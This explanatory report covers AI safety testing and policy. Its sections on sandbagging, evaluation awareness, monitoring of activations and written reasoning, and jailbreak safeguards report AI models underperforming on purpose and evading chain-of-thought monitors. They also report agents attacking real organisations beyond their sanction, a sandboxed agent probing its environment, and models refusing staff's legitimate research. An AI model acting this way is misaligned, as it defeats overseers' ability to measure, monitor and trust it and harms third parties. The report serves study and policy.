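A red team at UK AISI prepared five versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks meant to confuse the auditors. A blue team, which did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, try different prompts and read the models' internal activations. It identified one of the underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly classified all three normal models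 as underperforming.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

The training worked much better than the detection. Training on a single correct example from a test restored every sandbagger's full performance on that test. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. That ambiguity may not matter to a government that mainly needs to know how capable a model is, since it can measure the model after the training. But the government would need permission to train the model and a correct answer from the same test, because examples from other tests, on which the models were not underperforming, did not help.

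The study covered only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game. A model that the red team trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags without such training. The trained model may also be harder to detect, because it never has to reason about its strategy in writing.

### How much a pass should reassure

Bayes' rule shows what awareness does to the value of a test. Let π be the probability that a model is dangerous before the test, s the share of dangerous models the test catches, and f the share of safe models it wrongly flags. After a pass,

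P(dangerous | pass) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of these and never flags a safe model. The test passes 20 dangerous models and 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance (20/920) of being dangerous.

Now suppose half of the 80 models the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well. The test catches only 40, and 60 dangerous models pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is 60/960, or about 6%. A developer would report the same pass to a regulator in both cases.

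Repeating the test may not fix this. Suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise every test of this kind, and that each test independently catches 80% of the others. One pass again leaves a 6% risk. A second lowers it only to 5.5%, and further passes can never bring it below 5.3%, because the 50 dangerous models that recognise the tests pass every time. If no model recognised the tests, two passes would leave a risk of 0.4%.

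These inputs are illustrative. The AUROC scores in *EvalDetectBench* measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, so they cannot supply the missing input, which is how many dangerous models would change their behaviour. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish awareness scores alongside safety results. A regulator would then at least know which passes to treat with caution.

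### Artificial tests

The tests themselves may cause some of the worrying behaviour in these studies. A model might behave badly because it has worked out that it is in a simulation and its actions have no consequences. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya found many ways a test environment can be contrived. They also point out that several motives often fit the same action, so a model that breaks a rule may be scheming or merely confused.

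In the UK AISI sabotage study, for example, researchers instructed the model running the test to convince the tested model that the task was against its interests. The model running the test sometimes turned a harmless task about improving mathematics into one about having AI solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, which the tested models sometimes refused to do. When the researchers removed this pressure, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the pre-release Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help UK AISI staff with their actual research, so the refusals were not purely an artefact of the test.

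Experts disagree about how much weight such evidence deserves. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises 25 interviews, reports disagreement about whether honeypots are meaningful. A honeypot is a controlled scenario that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. If artificial scenarios cause 30% of safe models to misbehave, the test in the example above would flag 270 safe models along with the 80 dangerous ones, and only 23% of flagged models would be dangerous.

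That is a reason to investigate a failure before acting on it, but it does not make the behaviour harmless, because a model that takes a test for a simulation can still target real people. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By October 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests had taken action against real people and organisations, and the institute was examining why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

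### More realistic settings

One response is to make tests harder to tell apart from real use. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and instructions of a commercial coding assistant, then used the imitation to run ordinary tasks from their own institute. When they showed models pairs of real and imitation transcripts, most did worse than chance at picking out the test, and the best was right 62% of the time. Sabotage scenarios in the same setting were still easy to recognise as tests. The models' stated reasons often included the high stakes of the situation, which more realistic tools would not change.

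Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion need not invalidate a test. If a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in use. The argument fails if the model can recognise the test from some other clue.

Clues that an AI system is being tested are hard to remove. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (UK AISI, 2026) describes an experiment in which the institute placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and told it to find out as much as it could. The agent identified the institute, worked out a staff member's full name and inferred that it was in an evaluation. It recovered the same information after each attempt to tighten the environment. Removing more detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

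### Reading activations and written reasoning

Testers with white-box access can look for signs of deception inside the model, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, and were far more effective than reading transcripts. But they also raised false alarms on honest models, and the blue team had trouble judging how far to trust the probes. Outside researchers usually cannot use probes on closed models.

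Written reasoning is easier to inspect. Many models produce a chain of thought, a step-by-step text, before they answer or act. In 13 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring this text was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. The method works only if models write down the reasoning that matters. Encouragingly, earlier work by OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

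According to its system card, Astra controls its written reasoning more than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being detected, it succeeded, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. OpenAI also saw no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. The results show that Astra can evade detection, but leave open whether it would do so unprompted. They also make a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

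The decline may continue. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report based on the same 25 interviews, identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, including a change to designs in which models reason internally and produce no readable text. The report concludes that current methods are likely to become less effective without intervention and that white-box methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. UK AISI still thinks existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, so developers have some time to preserve readable reasoning and track whether it is deteriorating.

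### Sampling real use

Testing models on tasks from actual use avoids the need to invent a convincing scenario. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the better evidence that Astra behaves well in ordinary work. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. A commentary on the LessWrong forum, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, argues more broadly that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as good news could be a warning sign.

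Even a large sample can miss rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks on average, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no case in a sample of 54,000 tasks. Ordinary coding work also contains few of the high-stakes situations that sabotage tests try to create. Sampling can continue after release, when there is far more data, but any harm it finds may already have happened.

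## From test results to risk estimates and thresholds for action

A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs an estimate of the harm the model might cause, which a test score does not provide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model will do for its users or for criminals.

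Governments can try to estimate expected harm with a risk model, which combines test results with other information. They can instead set a threshold on something easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used to train a model.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for a different type of cyberattack. All nine have the same basic form:

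expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €1 million. The expected harm is €10 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by 50%, the harm rises about fivefold, to €51 million. A capability test mainly helps estimate the probability of success, so an official who relied only on the test would expect harm to rise by 50%.

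Murray and colleagues first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked experts how the factors would change if a model reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two benchmarks of cybersecurity tasks. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses. The team drew values at random from those ranges, multiplied them, and repeated the process to produce a distribution of possible harm. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the same steps for AI risks in general.

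Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attack types, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about the numbers of actors and attempts and the size of the harm than about the probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a count has no upper limit. The disagreement still matters because the factors are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of ten, the total harm is too. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

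For the other attack types, Murray and colleagues used language models instead of human experts. Where they could compare the two, the language models gave similar probabilities but were more confident and often predicted a smaller effect on the other factors. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. The risk models are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement, since two experts who disagree on the total can see which factor they disagree on.

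Biological attacks are harder to model because there are so few past cases. The table marks the factor with the weakest evidence.

| Link in the chain | Evidence for cyberattacks | Evidence for biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Threat intelligence, with wide expert disagreement | **Weakest-known link:** very few past attackers to count |
| Attempts per actor | Threat intelligence, with wide expert disagreement | Very few past attempts |
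| Probability of success | Benchmarks and records of past attacks | Benchmarks and a few laboratory trials, each covering part of the process |
| Harm per success | Losses from past attacks, with wide expert disagreement | Depends on the agent, and on how quickly authorities respond |

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the dispute over how many people would attempt a biological attack if they had the skill. Successful attacks are extremely rare, and people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will give the expertise to a potentially large number of malicious people who now lack it. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Neither can cite a count of the people who would attack, and no test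 of a model could provide one.

The probability that an attack succeeds also depends on a series of steps. As Steph Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), getting information out of a model is only a small step. An attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra says it is very hard to test the risk from end to end, so researchers rely on tests of single stages.

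Test results can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of succeeding overall. If AI raises one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 5.6%. If it raises every step to only 60%, the overall chance rises to 7.8%. A tester would probably be more alarmed by the large improvement in one step than by the five small ones, though the small ones add more risk.

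### A randomized trial in the laboratory

In an uplift trial, two comparable groups of people attempt the same tasks, but only one group is given an AI system. This measures the probability of success more directly than a benchmark can.

By early 2025 there was good reason to run such a trial in biology. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether a novice could turn that knowledge into working experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial of this question so far, run by the non-profit Active Site with one researcher from METR.

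The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models. Hong and colleagues then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

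Participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

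Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but a difference that large could plausibly have arisen by chance (p = 0.059). The difference in cell growing was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, but this is weaker evidence because it was one of several secondary comparisons and excluded people who had dropped out.

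Tests on a computer gave a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

Part of the gap comes from how people use the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Even on written questions, the novices got less from the models than they could have. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

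Hong and colleagues also found that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later analysed the participants' chats and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Wrong advice matters for forecasting because it is a barrier that better models could remove. If manual skill were the only barrier, better models might not help much.

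### What so small a trial could not detect

Both groups had so few successes that the trial could easily have missed a large effect, so its result does not show that AI gave no help.

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Let p₀ and p₁ be the true success rates without and with AI, and n₀ and n₁ the sizes of the groups. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the power is roughly

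power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − (p₁ − p₀)/SE), where SE = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁)

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. The standard error is then 4.7 percentage points and the difference only 5.8, which gives a power of about 34%. Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives 36%, and 73% if AI had tripled the odds. So even if AI had nearly doubled the number of successful novices, the trial would probably have found nothing significant.

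The confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about 2.6. With the rest of the risk chain held fixed, expected harm varies about elevenfold across that interval.

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report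 that the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

At the observed success rates, the same formula gives a requirement of about 315 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting doubled odds. A trial that large would be four times the size of the original and would take nearly 100,000 hours of participants' time in the laboratory. Developers might replace the models being tested before the results were available.

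Recording how far each person gets is a cheaper way to learn more. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, but the pattern does suggest that AI helped people get started and make progress. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the registered outcome.

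It is also uncertain how far the result applies outside the trial. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and buy materials, both of which the organisers provided. But an attacker could study at home, which the participants could not, and could choose newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. For mid-2025 models used by lightly trained novices, the result makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

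### Thresholds based on computing power

Risk estimates this uncertain are a poor basis for deciding which developers have legal duties. Legislators have instead relied on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until it was revoked.

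For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 family has models on both sides of the EU's threshold. Meta trained both models described below on about 15 trillion tokens.

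| Model | Calculation | Training FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below, at 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above, at 3.6 times |

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The correct figure is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above it. To confirm the figure, an authority also has to verify the developer's account of the training run.

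Even an accurate figure for training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating a token and then learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter. If the 70-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of its own attempts, that would add 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of its original training compute. The model could become much better at mathematics or coding and still be far below the compute threshold.

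Developers can also use more computing when the model is running, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Repeated attempts can make an unlikely success likely without adding to the model's training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with more computing at run time. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. As Ansari notes, none of the EU, US and UK regimes in the comparison sets a duty based on run-time computing.

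Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer uses a large model's output to train a small one, which gains some of the large model's abilities. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on them. Training the small model takes 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1% of the EU's threshold. Generating the text takes another 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total is still below the threshold. The small model would cross it only if the authority also counted the large model's original training.

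Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, across the whole industry. If that amount halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. As chips become cheaper, more developers of ordinary models would exceed the threshold. Legislators can change it, but any single number would miss some capable models, include some ordinary ones, or both.

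Ansari proposes supplementing training thresholds with controls on how people use models, and assesses 20 such controls. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and someone who can retrain a model can remove the controls built into it. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring training runs does. The ratings are largely Ansari's own judgment; a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

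How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the threshold triggers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend compute thresholds for duties such as registering a model with the government, where a misplaced threshold would mean some unnecessary paperwork for a company. They agree that a ban on releasing certain models would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits. They argue that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves. That seems right for deciding whom to ask for information, though a registration scheme would still miss the distilled model in the example above.

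### Thresholds based on capability, and who judges them

Developers' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, under which the developer commits to certain protections if a model can do some dangerous thing. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The table compares the biological thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025. Anthropic's thresholds also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

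| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy a weapon |
| Upper threshold | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human | The model substantially helps a state weapons programme with moderate resources |
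| Effect of crossing the lower threshold | Safeguards before release | Stronger security and safeguards against misuse |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |

The lower thresholds are similar, and both depend on words that no test defines. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. Whether a rise from 6.6% to 12.3% is meaningful depends on the number of actors, which nobody knows. It would certainly be meaningful if a million people might try, but perhaps not if ten might.

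Both companies also choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, and each has a commercial interest in the answer. Their boards have some oversight, and outside testers can advise. But when METR considered whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, it had to rely partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

In practice, companies have sometimes been cautious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. Being unable to rule out uplift is a much lower bar than having evidence of it. The main result of Hong and colleagues' trial did not prove uplift, but it also could not exclude a doubling of novices' success. A company that required proof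 of uplift before acting could therefore release its model without extra safeguards, while one that needed to exclude such a doubling would have to add them.

Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds more generally. A company that measures only capability cannot tell how much its protections reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. A model might also stay below separate thresholds for writing malicious code and for deceiving people, yet be dangerous because it can combine a fair amount of both. Murray and colleagues would prefer thresholds stated as expected harm, though the disagreements among their own experts show that such thresholds are still a long way off.

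The effect of a safeguard also depends on which other models are available. RAND tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in capability to frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. If people can already download a model with a dangerous ability, safeguards on a second model with the same ability prevent less harm. This is the reasoning behind the "marginal-risk" clauses that the EU's AI Office has discussed with developers. The reasoning is weaker when the new model is more capable or easier for a novice to use. It also gives every developer a reason to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the least careful competitor.

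### How much evidence should come first

Risk models and thresholds do not settle how dangerous a model is, so governments have to decide how much evidence to require before they act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend which error to prefer.

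In a 2024 article on science- and evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued that the risks behind "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The governor of California had used similar reasoning that year when he vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, saying that policy must be based on empirical evidence and science.

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose about their models. Researchers study easily measured harms and neglect others. Much of the research depends on industry money. A disaster that has not happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the flight that destroyed it, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes in a row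 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI or technology companies. It is fair to criticize the article for this, but the undisclosed ties do not show that the argument is wrong.

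Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labelling requirements do for food producers. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their assessment, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United Kingdom and United States one each.

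Critics might object that these duties are burdensome or would lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, democracy is working as it should. Their case is weaker where a process rule depends on technology that does not yet work well. For example, one of the 15 measures is labelling AI-generated content, and the EU's experience with text watermarks shows that a government can require this before anyone can reliably check compliance.

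Bommasani and the other 16 authors, with three more, set out a fuller position in the journal *Science* in July 2025, one much closer to that of their critics. This time the article lists the authors' ties to industry. They acknowledge that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what a government will do if certain evidence appears, so that people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on how to respond to it.

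Both sides now support rules that generate evidence, but they still differ in emphasis on restrictions aimed at harms nobody has observed. The *Science* article calls for policy to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. In their reply to the earlier article, Casper and colleagues argue that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that insists on firm estimates may wait indefinitely.

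### What a test is worth

A simple calculation can show when it is worth waiting for better evidence. Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 100 that has an 8% chance of happening. Without the rule, the expected loss is 8, so a government that cared only about the average outcome would not adopt it. If a perfect test could reveal whether the harm was coming, the government would adopt the rule only in the 8% of cases where it was needed, at an average cost of 0.8. The test reduces the expected loss from 8 to 0.8, so it is worth up to 7.2.

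Real tests are worth less. Suppose a test has the 36% power of the laboratory trial and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The government would adopt the rule after a positive result, which happens 7.5% of the time and adds about 0.75 to the expected loss. In 5.1% of all cases, the test would miss a real danger, which adds another 5.1. The expected loss would therefore fall from 8 to about 5.9, so the test is worth about 2.1. A reporting duty that made such a test possible at a cost of 1 would still be worthwhile, which supports the case for process rules even when the evidence they produce is imperfect.

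Waiting for a perfect test also carries risk. If a quarter of the danger falls in the period before the test is ready, there is a 2% chance that the harm happens first. The expected loss is then 2 from the delay plus 0.6 from adopting the rule in the remaining cases where it is needed. The total of 2.6 is still lower than the loss of 10 from adopting the rule immediately.

If the harm is 1,000, acting immediately becomes better than waiting for the perfect test, because the average loss is 20.6 from waiting and still 10 from acting. Even if people agree on every probability, those who expect moderate harms can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence while those who fear catastrophic ones ask for immediate action.

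The calculation treats the 8% as known, but the equivalent figure for most AI risks is not. The government can still decide without a precise figure. With a harm of 100 and no test available, the rule is worth its cost whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. If experts' estimates range from 2% to 6%, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because they would all reject the rule. If the estimates range from 5% to 20%, the decision depends on who is right, and research that narrows the range could change it.

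## Measuring how well safeguards hold

A government that considers a model dangerous might still allow its release if the safeguards make misuse hard enough. The decision then depends on how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

Developers usually combine several safeguards. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to refuse requests for clearly harmful cyber help. One monitoring model identifies exchanges about cybersecurity, and a second blocks responses that OpenAI's rules classify as high-risk. The company can restrict or ban accounts, and it gives verified security professionals wider access. Researchers call an input that gets past such protections a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request.

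### Counting expert hours

UK AISI measures the effort needed to break safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

Some systems had become much harder to break. UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, which the UK government described as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. Anyone who later got hold of the new jailbreak could probably use it in minutes, so the 7 hours apply only to the first breach. At €200 an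 hour, that breach cost about €1,400, which many criminal groups could afford.

The 40-fold figure also comes from one of the subjects where safeguards are strongest. UK AISI found that the same model was often much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of harmful request, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public competition to attack AI agents, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes the differences between models mostly to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

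OpenAI reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. The earlier biology test that took seven hours covered a different subject and used different requests, so the shorter time here does not mean that safeguards got weaker.

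Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool relies more on computing power than on expert time.

### Skill, blocked requests and repair time

The time experts need to get past safeguards is a poor guide to how novices would fare, and novices matter most if the concern is that AI will give dangerous skills to people who lack them. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a model may comply with a request without giving an accurate answer or one that a novice could use. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices struggled even though the models' safety classifiers were off. Measuring how much skill matters would require separate trials in which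 participants of different backgrounds try both to get past the safeguards and to use what they obtain.

Developers more often report the share of harmful requests that a system blocks. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

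Real attempts are not independent, since a repeated attack may keep failing for the same reason and an attacker can learn from failures. Still, results from several developers suggest that attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If attempts were independent, a system that blocked 93% of them would fail about as often over ten tries.

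The share also depends on who chooses the requests. OpenAI tested how often GPT-5.5 followed the company's cyber policy on two sets of difficult cases. The model followed it in 92.8% of cases from real use, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and in 97.5% of synthetic cases, up slightly from 97.3%. Both sets include legitimate requests, which matters because a system that refused everything would block 100% of attacks.

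A different approach is to accept that breaches will happen and measure how quickly the developer closes them. In 2025, Anthropic described paying rewards to people who report universal jailbreaks, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of others. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak T days after the developer closes the last one, and the developer takes d days to notice and close it. The system is then open for this share of the time:

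d / (T + d)

If T is 60 days and d is 5, the system is open about 8% of the time. Making jailbreaks twice as hard to find would lower that to about 4%, and so would closing them twice as fast. A regulator who looked only at expert hours would miss the benefit of closing them faster. But d is hard to measure, because an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may never appear in the developer's records. Some developers also check that old breaches stay closed. OpenAI, for example, says it tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

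None of these measures is standard, partly because they measure different things and partly because testers choose their own requests and definitions of success. When Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it published an early draft of a scale for jailbreak severity. Even with an agreed scale, a government comparing two developers would have to hold constant the attackers' skill, prior knowledge and available time, as well as which safeguards are switched on.

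### Why layers fail together

One safeguard may catch what another misses, which is the reason to combine them. Bengio and colleagues call this approach "defence-in-depth" and note that each current technique has flaws. Multiplying the failure rates of the layers gives the failure rate of the whole system only if the layers fail independently.

Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

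Now suppose that 5% of attacks disguise the request in a way that no layer recognises. Each layer misses all of these, plus an independent 5.3% of the other attacks, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The chance that all three layers fail is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

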